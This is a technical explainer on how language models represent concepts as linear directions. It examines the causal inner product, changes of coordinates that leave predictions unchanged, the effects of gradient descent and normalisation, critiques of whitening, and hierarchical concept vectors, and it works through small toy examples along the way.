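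If there are too many concepts, there may be no vector that changes one of them alone. Suppose that in two dimensions, language, with direction (1, 1), and capitalisation, with direction (0, 1), both count as separable from gender. A vector that changes only gender must have a zero product with both directions, but only the zero vector does. Joshi and colleagues expect language models to encode far more concepts than they have dimensions, so this could easily happen in a real model. They avoid the problem by considering only the concepts that vary in their data and assuming that there are no more of these than dimensions.

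The definition also has to cover all vectors in the embedding space, including those that no text produces. Perhaps no two actual texts meet the second condition exactly. In that case, if the definition covered only actual texts, every vector would satisfy it trivially, because no pair could contradict it.

Seeing that a vector has the desired effect doesn't settle the matter either. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) steered the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B toward traits such as formality and politeness. Adding a random orthogonal vector to the steering vector changed the measured traits by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Two methods of finding a sentiment vector for Llama gave vectors with a cosine of −0.54 but similar measured effects, although this would also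 happen if neither vector affected sentiment much. The tests measured five traits of the output, whereas the second condition covers every separable concept, so vectors that look equivalent in these tests may still have different side effects.

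## Does training fix the angles between concept directions?

In the toy model, the gender probe can't also serve as the gender steering direction because it is at 45 degrees to the language direction. But Park and colleagues show that this angle can change without changing any of the model's probabilities. Training scores the model on those probabilities, so the score doesn't depend on the angle.

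### The same model at 6 degrees

Take any invertible matrix A and any vector b. Replace every word vector γ by Aγ + b, and every context embedding λ by A⁻ᵀλ, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A with its rows and columns swapped. The new logit is

(A⁻ᵀλ)·(Aγ + b) = λ·γ + (A⁻ᵀλ)·b.

In the first term, A and its inverse cancel. The second term is the same for every word, so it drops out in the softmax. The model's next-word probabilities are therefore unchanged for every text.

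For the toy model, let b = 0 and A = diag(1, 0.1), which keeps the first coordinate and divides the second by 10. Then A⁻ᵀ = diag(1, 10), which multiplies the second coordinate by 10.

| Vector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| γ(king) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| γ(queen) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| γ(roi) | (1, 1) | (1, 0.1) |
| γ(reine) | (2, 1) | (2, 0.1) |
| λ(Long live the) | (−1, −1) | (−1, −10) |
| Gender steering direction | (1, −1) | (1, −10) |
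| Language steering direction | (0, 1) | (0, 10) |

The logit of "reine" after "Long live the" is still (−1)(2) + (−10)(0.1) = −3. But the gender and language directions among the words are now (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), which are about 6 degrees apart. The angle between the two steering directions has grown from 135 to 174 degrees. If A instead had rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), the two word directions would be orthogonal. We can get any angle between 0 and 180 degrees by changing A, so Park and colleagues look for a principle for choosing it.

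Recommender systems have the same problem. They score an item for a user by an inner product, but engineers often compare items with each other by cosine. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear models of this kind. If training penalises only the product of the user and item matrices, one can rescale each dimension freely. In a special case they solve exactly, one such rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero.

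*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem comes from the training. Forcing the item vectors to have length 1 during training removes the freedom to rescale them, whereas normalising them afterwards does not. This defence doesn't help much with ordinary language models, which normalise the hidden state but let the word vectors have any length.

### What survives a change of coordinates

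The product of a vector in one space with a vector in the other doesn't change, because A and its inverse cancel. For example, the gender probe still has a product of zero with the language steering direction, since (1, 0)·(0, 10) = 0. The relation between a concept's two representations therefore doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

Parallel directions also stay parallel. If the step from "king" to "queen" is a multiple of the step from "man" to "woman", multiplying both by A keeps it the same multiple. Linear separability is preserved as well. If a probe β separates French texts from English ones, then Aβ separates them in the new coordinates and gives every text the same score. But lengths, cosines and nearest neighbours can all change.

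This makes it risky to add a probe direction to a context embedding. In the original toy model, adding the language probe (1, 1) raises the log-odds of "roi" against "king" by 2 and of "queen" against "king" by 1. In the new coordinates, the language probe is (1, 0.1), and adding it raises the same log-odds by 1.01 and 1. The two versions make identical predictions, but the unwanted change in gender is half the intended change in language in the first version and almost equal to it in the second.

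### When the predictions determine everything else

If a model meets a condition that Marconato and colleagues call diversity, any other model with the same number of dimensions and the same predictions is related to it by an invertible matrix, as above, so parallelism and separability depend only on the predictions. Diversity requires the context embeddings to span the whole space, meaning that we can build every vector by scaling and adding them. The word vectors must do the same after we subtract the vector of one pivot word. The toy model is diverse because the embeddings of "Long live the" and "Vive la" span the plane, and so do the vectors of "queen" and "roi" after we subtract the vector of "king".

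Without diversity, the two models can differ more. Suppose we add a third coordinate to the toy model that is 0 for every text and every word except "reine", for which it is 5. The logits, and so the model's behaviour, don't change, because the 5 is always multiplied by 0. But the step from "king" to "queen" is now (1, 0, 0) and the step from "roi" to "reine" is (1, 0, 5). These steps are about 79 degrees apart, so the two word pairs no longer share a gender direction.

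Marconato and colleagues deal with this by isolating the parts of the vectors that affect the logits. Projecting the span of the word vectors onto the span of the context embeddings gives this part of the embedding space, and projecting the other way gives the corresponding part of the unembedding space. Both parts have the same number of dimensions, which the paper calls the model's effective complexity. In the example it is 2, although the vectors have three coordinates. If the context embeddings were nonzero only in the first and second coordinates, and the word vectors only in the first and third, it would be 1.

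They prove that two models make the same predictions exactly when invertible linear maps connect the parts of their spaces that affect predictions, and these maps together preserve all inner products. The models can have different numbers of dimensions, but their effective complexity must be the same. The predictions don't constrain the rest of each space, so steps between words need to be parallel only within the part that affects predictions. Two steps are parallel there if and only if the log-odds of one word pair are a fixed multiple of the log-odds of the other after every text, which can be checked from the outputs alone.

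### All or none

The title of their paper refers to a property of questions. Appending "Is the text written in English?" to a text produces a new context embedding, from which the model predicts "yes" or "no". The model represents the question linearly if the part of this new embedding that decides between the answers is a linear function of the embedding of the text alone, plus a constant. A linear probe on the original text's embedding can then predict the answer without running the question through the model.

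The theorem is that either all models with the same predictions have this property or none do, if two conditions hold, both of which diversity guarantees. The differences between the answer words' unembeddings must lie in the part of the unembedding space that affects predictions, and the directions that the probe reads must lie in the part of the embedding space that affects predictions.

The second condition is easy to break. Suppose again that there are three coordinates, but that every word has 0 in the third. The vocabulary now includes "yes" and "no", with γ(yes) − γ(no) = (1, 0, 0). A formal text has the embedding (1, 2, 1) and a casual one has (1, 2, −1). After the question "Is this text formal?", the first coordinate of the new embedding is 1 for the formal text and −1 for the casual one. If the same pattern holds for all texts, a probe that reads the third coordinate of the original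 embedding gives the log-odds of "yes" exactly.

A second model could differ only in setting the third coordinate of every context embedding to 0. It would make the same predictions, including its answers to the question, because no word uses that coordinate. But both texts would then have the embedding (1, 2, 0), so no probe on that embedding could tell them apart. The second model can still answer the question because it processes the text and the question together, and its earlier layers may well carry the information.

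Real models probably satisfy diversity. Park and colleagues use the inverse of the covariance matrix of LLaMA-2's word vectors. This inverse exists only if the differences between those vectors span all 4,096 dimensions. The context embeddings very likely span the space too, because there are so many possible texts.

A bigger limitation is that the theorem requires exactly equal predictions, which two separately trained models won't have. Marconato and colleagues point out that a model with a fixed number of dimensions may be unable to match the distribution of real text, and that a softmax can never give a word a probability of zero. So the theorem shows which properties follow from a model's predictions, but it doesn't imply that Llama and Qwen must share them.

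It also doesn't explain the parallel steps that researchers often show with principal component analysis, which plots vectors along the directions in which they vary most. Large distortions in the parts that don't count would dominate these plots, yet the steps still look parallel. Marconato and colleagues suggest that diversity may hold, or that the training algorithm or the architecture favours some of the equivalent models over others.

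### Does gradient descent prefer certain angles?

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that the training algorithm fixes these angles. They start by observing that unrelated concepts in LLaMA-2 are often nearly orthogonal under the ordinary inner product, even though the training objective gives no reason to expect this.

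Their explanation begins with texts that settle a concept. If a text makes clear that the ruler is a woman, "king" should have almost no probability compared with "queen", and the softmax can achieve this only with a very large difference in logits. Let u be the step from "king" to "queen", and let v be the step between the embeddings of a text that settles on a man and one that settles on a woman. Training then has to make u·v large. Jiang and colleagues study the loss exp(−u·v), for which one step of gradient descent is

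u ← u + ηL v and v ← v + ηL u,

where L is the current loss and η is the step size. Each vector gains a bit of the other, so they turn toward each other. Starting from u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) with η = 0.5, the cosine between them is 0.8 after one step and 0.90 after two. In the limit it is 1.

If this happens for every concept, each concept's word direction and steering direction point the same way. A concept's steering direction is orthogonal to the word direction of any concept separable from it, so the word directions of separable concepts would also be orthogonal to each other. The word directions for gender and language, for example, would be 90 degrees apart rather than 45 or 6.

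The argument works because gradient descent, unlike the loss, depends on the coordinates. Stretching the example with the same A as before leaves u at (1, 0) and changes v to (0, 10). The product u·v is still 0, so the loss is the same. But after one step the product is 50.5, compared with 1 in the original coordinates. Rotating both vectors would not have changed the product after the step. Gradient descent therefore treats stretched versions of a model differently but not rotated ones, which gives the ordinary inner product a special status.

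It is less clear how much of this carries over to a real language model. The proof covers one concept at a time and only texts that settle it, and it assumes that all the vectors start out orthogonal and equally long. It also treats context embeddings as free vectors that training can move directly, whereas a transformer computes them from weights that all texts share. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between the two kinds of direction was 0.97 to 0.99. For LLaMA-2, Jiang and colleagues compared the embeddings of French and Spanish versions of the same sentences from books. The average difference aligned best with the French⇒Spanish word direction, as predicted, but the cosine was only about 0.35, an angle of roughly 70 degrees. That is far above chance in 4,096 dimensions, but the two directions are still far from matching. The near-orthogonality of unrelated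 concepts is weaker evidence, because two random directions in that many dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway.

Jiang and colleagues' theorem also doesn't cover Adam. Developers usually train language models with Adam or one of its variants, which adjust the step size for each coordinate separately. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained copies of a transformer that differed only by rotations inside the attention heads. The copies stayed equivalent under gradient descent, but with Adam they separated at the first step, and the matrix products that determine attention ended up 56% apart. Singh didn't test the output layer, but logits are products of the same form, so Adam's results probably depend on the coordinate axes there too. The tendency may still hold with Adam, since Jiang and colleagues found a similar linear pattern with it in their simulations.

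Penalties on large weights could also favour certain angles. Steck and colleagues show that penalising the two matrices separately, which resembles the weight decay common in deep learning, leaves only rotations free, and rotations don't change angles. In the toy model, the squared coordinates of the four words and two texts add up to 15 in the original version and 508 in the stretched one, so such a penalty would strongly favour the original. But context embeddings aren't weights, so weight decay affects them only indirectly. Steck and colleagues also leave open whether the resulting cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

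### Normalisation and additive layers

So far A could be any invertible matrix, but a transformer also has to be able to produce A⁻ᵀλ. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so all layers must use the same coordinates. Changing them means changing every matrix that reads from the hidden state or writes to it, as *ARO* (2026) describes. Most current models also apply RMSNorm, which divides the hidden state by a measure of its length, before each part of a layer. Stretching a vector along one axis changes its length, but rotating it doesn't, and *SliceGPT* (2024) uses this to rotate the hidden states of a whole network without changing its output. According to *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026), the only other change of this kind is multiplying all coordinates by the same factor. Neither rotation nor scaling changes an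 angle, so the architecture seems to rule out the 6-degree version.

Training doesn't quite fix the angles, because RMSNorm usually has a second step that multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. In a model with separate input and output tables, such as LLaMA-2, we can multiply the final RMSNorm's gain for the second coordinate by 10 and divide the second column of the unembedding matrix by 10 without changing the model's output. This is the change from 45 to 6 degrees. In a tied model, dividing the column would also change the input embeddings. Moving all the final gains into the unembedding matrix, a common first step before rotating a network, changes the angles between word vectors too. Anyone who reports a cosine between two rows of that matrix should therefore state whether the rows include the gains.

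If the gains stay where they are, most rotations of the hidden state change the model's output. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that only reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs preserve the output, unless some coordinates have identical gains throughout the network. LayerNorm, an older method that also subtracts the average coordinate, allows reordering, but the signs must all be flipped together. In seven models, permitted changes moved the logits by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. Flipping random signs in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, moved them by over 100.

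Sweeney's theorem only covers rewriting the weights of a given network, though. Another network with the same predictions could still put gender and language at a different angle. A cosine of 0.7 between two word directions depends on the particular network and on where its gains are stored, so it is weak evidence that the two concepts are related.

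## Can one inner product make the two representations agree?

In the toy model, gender's probe direction (1, 0) differs from its steering direction (1, −1) because the word directions for gender and language aren't orthogonal. Whether two directions are orthogonal depends on the inner product, so Park and colleagues look for one under which separable concepts are orthogonal. They prove that this inner product converts each concept's probe direction into its steering direction, and they propose a way to estimate it from the word vectors alone.

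### The causal inner product

Apart from the ordinary inner product, u·v, there are many others, all of the form

⟨u, v⟩ = u·(Mv),

where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive product with itself. Lengths and angles follow from the product in the usual way, so a different M can make different vectors orthogonal.

Park and colleagues call an inner product causal if ⟨γ̄_W, γ̄_Z⟩ = 0 for every pair of causally separable concepts W and Z. The ordinary inner product isn't causal in the toy model, because the gender and language directions have an inner product of 1.

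An inner product also connects the two spaces by pairing each word direction γ̄_W with a vector in the embedding space. Taking the inner product of γ̄_W with the difference between two word vectors, γ(y′) − γ(y), gives a number. A vector v in the embedding space also gives a number for each such difference, because adding v to a context embedding changes the log-odds of y′ against y by v·(γ(y′) − γ(y)). The partner of γ̄_W is the v that gives the same number as γ̄_W for every difference. This pairing is called the Riesz isomorphism. In coordinates, the partner is Mγ̄_W, where M is the matrix of the inner product.

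The unification theorem is that, for a causal inner product, the partner of a concept's unembedding representation is its embedding representation:

λ̄_W = Mγ̄_W, up to a positive factor.

The inner product of γ̄_W with itself is positive, and its inner product with γ̄_Z is zero for every concept Z separable from W. Mγ̄_W therefore meets the lemma's two conditions for a steering direction. If there are enough separable concepts to form a basis, only one direction meets both conditions, so Mγ̄_W must be the steering direction.

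### Estimating it from random words

We could find M by measuring the word directions of thousands of concepts and solving for a matrix that makes the separable ones orthogonal. Park and colleagues consider this infeasible, so they add an assumption about the vocabulary. Under this assumption, if we draw a word from the vocabulary, with every word equally likely, learning that it is French should tell us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This could fail in running text, where French words might well refer to men more often.

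Formally, the assumption is that if W and Z are separable and γ is the vector of a random word, then λ̄_W·γ and λ̄_Z·γ are independent. In the toy model, the gender steering direction (1, −1) gives "king" and "roi" a score of 0 and "queen" and "reine" a score of 1. The language steering direction (0, 1) gives the English words 0 and the French words 1. Half the words in each language are female, so the two scores are independent. The proof requires only that they be uncorrelated, which is weaker.

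Now suppose there are d concepts, each separable from all the others, whose word directions form a basis. Scale every direction so that its causal inner product with itself is 1, and make the directions the columns of a matrix G. Since different columns are orthogonal under the causal inner product,

GᵀMG = I, and therefore M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix. By the unification theorem, the columns of MG are the steering directions. The covariances between the scores they give to a random word are the entries of GᵀM Cov(γ) MG. By assumption, all entries off the diagonal are zero, so this is a diagonal matrix, which Park and colleagues write as D⁻¹. The first equation implies that GᵀM = G⁻¹, so

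Cov(γ) = G D⁻¹ Gᵀ.

The theory doesn't determine D. A symmetric matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, and making d directions orthogonal to one another imposes d(d − 1)/2 conditions. That leaves d numbers to choose, or 4,096 for LLaMA-2. Park and colleagues concede that they have no principle for choosing them and set D = I. Then Cov(γ) = GGᵀ = M⁻¹, so

M = Cov(γ)⁻¹.

Apart from an overall scale, this is the only choice that lets us compute M without knowing the concept directions in G. It amounts to assuming that every concept's scores have the same variance across the vocabulary when its direction is scaled to length 1.

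The choice of D affects some angles, but not which of the d concepts are orthogonal or which way their steering directions point. In the toy model, the matrices [4, −4; −4, 8] and [1, −1; −1, 10] both make gender and language orthogonal. The step from "king" to "reine", which changes both concepts, is 45 degrees from the gender direction under the first matrix and 72 degrees under the second. A causal inner product of zero therefore has a clear meaning, but a nonzero value such as 0.3 depends partly on the arbitrary choice of D.

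### Four words at the corners of a square

The covariance matrix of the four word vectors is [0.5, 0.25; 0.25, 0.25], and its inverse is

M = [4, −4; −4, 8].

Multiplying the gender direction (1, 0) by M gives (4, −4), and multiplying the language direction (1, 1) gives (0, 4). These are multiples of the steering directions (1, −1) and (0, 1) found earlier by a separate argument about zero products. The causal inner product of the two word directions is (1, 0)·(0, 4) = 0, as it should be.

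We can also change the coordinates so that the causal inner product becomes the ordinary one. This requires a matrix A with AᵀA = M, such as the one with rows (2, −2) and (0, 2). As before, we multiply the word vectors by A and the context embeddings by A⁻ᵀ, which leaves every logit the same.

| Vector | Original | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| γ(king) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| γ(queen) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
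| γ(roi) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| γ(reine) | (2, 1) | (2, 2) |
| λ(Long live the) | (−1, −1) | (−0.5, −1) |
| Gender probe | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Gender steering vector | (4, −4) | (2, 0) |

The words now form a square, and the probe and steering vectors for gender coincide. Each coordinate has a variance of 1 across the four words, and the coordinates have zero covariance. A change of coordinates that does this is called whitening. Park and colleagues use the symmetric square root of M for A, which gives the same square, rotated.

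The causal inner product also gives the same result for every equivalent version of a model. If we stretch the toy model so that the two word directions are 6 degrees apart, the covariance matrix changes too. Its inverse becomes [4, −40; −40, 800], and the causal inner product of the two directions, (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), is still zero.

For embeddings, the matching matrix is Cov(γ) instead of its inverse. Nguyen and Leng try it as one of two ways to measure the length of a difference between activations. Under this measure, the length of a vector is the standard deviation, across the vocabulary, of the logit changes it causes. The vector (1, −1) changes the four logits by 0, 1, 0 and 1, so its length is 0.5. A change to the context embedding therefore counts as large if it changes the logits of different words by very different amounts.

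### Does the vocabulary meet the assumptions?

Suppose the tokeniser split "reine" into two pieces, as LLaMA-2's does with "princess". The vocabulary would then have three words, with only a male one in French. The inverse covariance would be [6, −3; −3, 6], which converts the gender direction into (6, −3). Adding this vector would raise the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 6, but also those of "roi" against "king" by 3. The estimated angle between gender and language would be 60 degrees instead of 90. The three remaining word vectors haven't changed, so the error comes entirely from the missing word.

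A real vocabulary has many more words, so a single gap matters less. But it also contains word fragments, punctuation and pieces of code, and each of these counts as much as "king" in the covariance.

The derivation also requires exactly d concepts that are all separable from one another. Even the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues studied aren't all separable, since ten involve verb forms and four are language pairs. The theorem only requires a word for each combination of values within a pair of concepts, so the size of the vocabulary doesn't rule out finding d such concepts. If every combination across all the concepts needed its own word, 15 concepts would need 2¹⁵ = 32,768 words, more than LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens.

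If there are more than d such concepts, no causal inner product exists, because at most d nonzero vectors can be mutually orthogonal. An inner product can at best make the concepts nearly orthogonal. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that linear representation doesn't guarantee even this. The vector that represents a feature and the vector that reads it out can be almost orthogonal, and two different features can have almost the same direction. Each feature's two directions are guaranteed to roughly agree, and different features to be nearly orthogonal, only if all these vectors have lengths near 1.

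For a single concept, however, the formula works under a weaker condition. Suppose we can split each word vector into a multiple of γ̄_W and a remainder, where the remainders lie in a space that contains the word directions of all separable concepts but not γ̄_W. If the multiple is uncorrelated with the remainder across the vocabulary, then Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W is the correct steering direction, however many concepts make up the remainder. The condition seems roughly plausible for gender if the vocabulary has about as many female words as male ones and they are otherwise similar. It seems less plausible for English⇒French in LLaMA-2, whose training data was 90% English, because its French tokens probably also differ from its English ones in length and frequency.

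### The evidence from LLaMA-2 and Gemma

To test the estimate, Park and colleagues computed the causal inner product for all 351 pairs of their 27 concepts and plotted the absolute values as a heatmap. Most values are close to zero. The larger ones mostly occur within groups of related concepts, such as the ten verb concepts and the four language pairs. Capitalisation also has larger values with some of the language pairs.

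Most separable concepts in LLaMA-2 are also nearly orthogonal under the ordinary inner product. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent. Park and colleagues suggest that the initialisation or training procedure may favour word vectors with similar variance in every direction. M would then be close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and the two inner products would nearly agree.

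The two inner products differ clearly for some concepts, though. The direction from frequent to infrequent words, such as "bad" to "terrible", has a large ordinary inner product with many concepts that should be separable from it, and the causal inner product makes these values much smaller. English⇒French has a small ordinary inner product with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish but a large causal one. Its causal inner product with German⇒Spanish, which doesn't involve French, stays close to zero.

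On Gemma-2B, the causal inner product still reflects the relations between concepts, but the ordinary one does not. Park and colleagues suspect this is because Gemma ties its input and output tables, which may make the origin of the unembedding space meaningful. Shifting the origin can't be the direct cause, because it leaves the differences between word vectors unchanged. But tying could also stretch the table in some directions, which whitening would undo.

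They also checked that the steering directions of separable concepts give uncorrelated scores to LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens. This adds no new evidence. With M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, the covariance between two concepts' scores is

(Mγ̄_W)·Cov(γ)(Mγ̄_Z) = γ̄_W·(Mγ̄_Z),

which is the causal inner product already shown in the heatmap.

The same formula provided the vectors for their steering experiment with "king" and "queen". Park and colleagues also looked at which words became most probable in the whole vocabulary. They added α times the male⇒female vector to the context embedding of three texts, with these results for the top word:

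| Text | α = 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long live the | king | Queen | queen | queen | queen |
| The prince matured and eventually became the | king | king | em | queen | queen |
| In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a | king | king | her | woman | woman |

For "Long live the" with α = 0.4, the five most probable words are "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women". So besides replacing "king" with "queen", the vector makes female words in general more probable, including some that fit the text less well. After the text about the prince, "wife" is among the top five.

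The odd results in the second and third rows come from word pieces. "Em" is the beginning of "emperor". "Her" is already the fourth most probable token in the third text before steering, probably as the beginning of "hereditary". The same token is also the pronoun, so a vector that promotes female words also promotes "hereditary". These results don't contradict the intervention theorem, which is only about odds, but Park and colleagues later switched to using information geometry to measure changes in the whole probability distribution.

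*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on the unembedding matrix with and without whitening. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large set of directions and describes each vector as a sum of a few of them. Without whitening, the learned directions were completely different and had no coherent meaning. This supports whitening as a preparatory step, but not necessarily the causal explanation for it, because any method that stops a few high-variance directions from dominating might help in the same way.

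### Are unrelated words orthogonal too?

The near-zero values in the heatmap have a simpler explanation. Two random directions in d dimensions have a cosine of about 1/√d in size, which is 0.016 for LLaMA-2. Most pairs of concepts would therefore be nearly orthogonal even if their directions had nothing to do with meaning. As Lee and colleagues recount, Golechha and Nandi raised this objection in 2024, and later work showed that whitening can make random vectors nearly orthogonal without any causal separability.

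Whitening contributes by removing the high-variance directions that unrelated vectors might otherwise share. The three-word vocabulary is an extreme case. Whitening turns any three words in a plane into an equilateral triangle, provided they don't lie on a line, so the angle between gender and language would have been 60 degrees whatever the model had learned. More generally, whitening makes all the words equally far apart whenever the number of dimensions is one less than the number of words. LLaMA-2 has about eight times as many tokens as dimensions, so its word vectors don't have to be equally far apart after whitening, but in 4,096 dimensions they can come close.

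Golechha and Nandi ran their controls on Gemma-2B, mainly to test a later claim about orthogonality in concept hierarchies. They found the same near-orthogonality for joy and sadness, which they expected to point in opposite directions, and for made-up categories of random objects. It even appeared when they replaced the trained unembedding matrix with random numbers. The emotion test is the least convincing, because "joy" and "sadness" appear in similar contexts and could well have similar vectors. The random-matrix result is much harder to dismiss, because nothing in that matrix was learned.

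Related concepts can also look unrelated after whitening. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tested two models on 120 pairs, each containing a mathematical structure and a more general one that includes it. With whitened activations, the results imply a cosine of about 0.1 between the paired concepts' vectors, assuming the vectors are equally long, compared with about 0.02 for random unrelated concepts. In *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026), a form of whitening raised the angle between two related planes in the hidden states to the range seen for unrelated planes. Yet the two planes had a closely aligned direction, which alone gave about 47% of the above-chance accuracy obtained by predicting one plane's variable from the whole plane. Both studies whitened hidden states, but whitening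 word vectors carries the same risk.

The blocks in the heatmap are also less informative than they look. If three whitened vectors are orthogonal and equally long, subtracting one from each of the other two gives differences with a cosine of 0.5, as in the equilateral triangle. Several of the verb concepts share words, such as "add, adding" and "adding, adds", and the lists for English⇒French and French⇒German probably share French words. At least part of each block would therefore appear even if every word had a random vector. The overlap between capitalisation and the language pairs is better evidence, because it follows a known spelling rule and doesn't seem to come from shared words. One could check this by replacing each word's vector with that of a random word, using the same replacement wherever the word appears, and redrawing the heatmap.

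The steering experiment is better evidence because high dimension alone can't explain its result, though it covers only a few words. Suppose all whitened word vectors were equally long and unrelated, and "king" and "queen" were one of the 11 pairs behind the gender direction. Adding the gender vector would then raise "queen" relative to "king", but it would also lower "king" relative to every other word, so "King" with a capital would gain on "king" half as much as "queen" does, just as "roi" did in the three-word vocabulary. If the pair weren't among the 11, neither "queen" nor "King" should gain noticeably on "king". Park and colleagues instead found a clear gain for "queen" and no change for "King".

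### Applications across languages and models

Marinov and colleagues computed the same heatmap for their three newer models and found that language pairs with no language in common were mostly close to orthogonal. They concede that whitening in high dimensions can produce near-orthogonality by itself, so they focus on the exceptions. These follow known relationships between languages, which random vectors wouldn't do.

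This is a sensible response to the objection, but some of the overlap may have other causes. Their 28 language pairs form 378 combinations of two, and 168 of these have a language in common, so we would expect considerable overlap there anyway. Two directions also overlap if the same token serves as a Spanish word in one list and a Portuguese word in another, because both directions then contain the same vector. To show that the model itself relates the two languages, the analysis would have to be repeated without the shared tokens. Marinov and colleagues suggest that the overlaps could help predict when a safety filter developed in one language will work in another, but they didn't test this on a filter.

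Acharya and colleagues tested whether the causal inner product helps carry concept directions from one language to another. The standard method finds the rotation that best matches two sets of vectors. They first whitened the vectors using the word covariance, and compared the results with those from a fake covariance that had the same variances along random directions. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening with the real covariance beat the plain rotation in 50.3% of cases and whitening with the fake one did so in 51.0%, a difference well within chance.

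So the directions in the real covariance matrix made no measurable difference. But neither version was better than no whitening at all, so there was no improvement to explain. The method may also use the wrong transformation. It seems to apply the inverse square root of the covariance, which is right for word vectors, to directions in the hidden state. According to the theory, vectors in the embedding space need the square root itself. The null result is therefore a reason not to use this particular method, but weak evidence against the causal inner product.

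Another of their findings does fit the theory. Concept directions in the hidden states lie mostly along directions in which word vectors vary little, whereas the differences within concept pairs lean toward the directions in which word vectors vary most. We would expect this contrast from the formula λ̄_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W, because the inverse covariance shrinks the high-variance parts of a vector and enlarges the rest. In the toy model, the direction of greatest variance accounts for 72% of the squared length of the gender probe but only 5% for the gender steering vector. The agreement is only qualitative, because Acharya and colleagues obtained their hidden-state directions from words the model had read, not from texts matched on everything except the next word. In four of the 17 models, the hidden-state concept directions also showed this tendency no more strongly than random directions did.

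*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) cites the causal inner product as a reason to whiten representations before comparing language and vision models, so that arbitrary differences in coordinates don't hide similarities between them. But it whitens with the covariance of the representations, whereas Park and colleagues use the covariance of the output words. Park and colleagues' argument depends on drawing random words and doesn't carry over to a sample of texts or images, in which separable concepts may well be correlated. If most of the French texts in the sample were about men, whitening would treat that correlation as part of the geometry to be removed.

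## How are concepts with many values or no opposite represented?

The gender direction comes from word pairs such as "king" and "queen", but many concepts, such as "is an animal", have no such pairs. A counterfactual partner for "dog" would have to name something like a dog in every respect except being an animal, and no word does. "Table" and "oak" aren't animals, but they also differ from "dog" in many other ways. The contrast between mammal and bird has the same problem, because no particular bird is the counterpart of a dog.

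Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to concepts with many values or no opposite in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They call "is an animal" a feature, which a word either has or lacks, and mammal⇒bird a contrast between two features. They work in whitened coordinates, where a concept's probe and steering directions are the same. We write g(y) for the vector of the word y in these coordinates.

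### Why a feature has a length

A feature corresponds to a set of words, such as all words that name animals. A concept is subordinate to a feature if all its words belong to that set. For example, mammal and the contrast mammal⇒bird are both subordinate to animal. The earlier definition required a steering vector to leave separable concepts unchanged. Park and colleagues now also require it to leave subordinate concepts unchanged, because a vector that made animal words more probable but also favoured bird words over mammal words would represent a mixture of concepts.

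This is a strict requirement, because any two animal words form a subordinate concept. Adding v to a context embedding changes the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" by v·(g(dog) − g(cat)). The change has to be zero, so both words must have the same product with v. By the same argument, all words that don't name animals share one product, and we can shift the origin of the word vectors to make it zero. This gives the theorem on magnitudes. If a unit vector u represents the feature w, then for a suitable origin there is a number b_w > 0 such that

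u·g(y) = b_w if y has the feature, and u·g(y) = 0 if it doesn't.

The male⇒female direction had no natural length, but a feature's vector has one, b_w. Park and colleagues define the vector as ℓ_w = b_w u, so its product with every word that has the feature is b_w².

In the four-word example, whitening moved "king" to (0, 0), "queen" to (2, 0), "roi" to (0, 2) and "reine" to (2, 2). For "is French", the unit vector (0, 1) has a product of 0 with the English words and 2 with the French ones. So b is 2, and the feature's vector is (0, 2), which has a product of 4 with each French word. A feature that only "reine" has would need a nonzero vector that has the same product with each of the other three words, but no such vector exists because those words don't lie on a line. Similarly, Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,048 of its 256,000 tokens could each have an exact vector of their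 own.

Park and colleagues expect training to produce only approximate vectors, whose products scatter around b_w and 0 with a spread that is small compared with b_w.

### A category with three values

Once features have lengths, we can subtract them. Park and colleagues prove that the contrast mammal⇒bird is represented by ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal. To see how this works, take a vocabulary of four words with the vectors dog = (3, 0, 0), owl = (0, 3, 0), trout = (0, 0, 3) and table = (0, 0, 0). The theorem on magnitudes then gives these feature vectors:

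| Feature | Vector | Product with dog | with owl | with trout | with table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mammal | (3, 0, 0) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bird | (0, 3, 0) | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| fish | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| animal | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The contrast mammal⇒bird is (−3, 3, 0), and mammal⇒fish is (−3, 0, 3). The third contrast, bird⇒fish, is the second minus the first, so the three contrasts span only two dimensions. For k values in general position, the contrasts span k − 1 dimensions.

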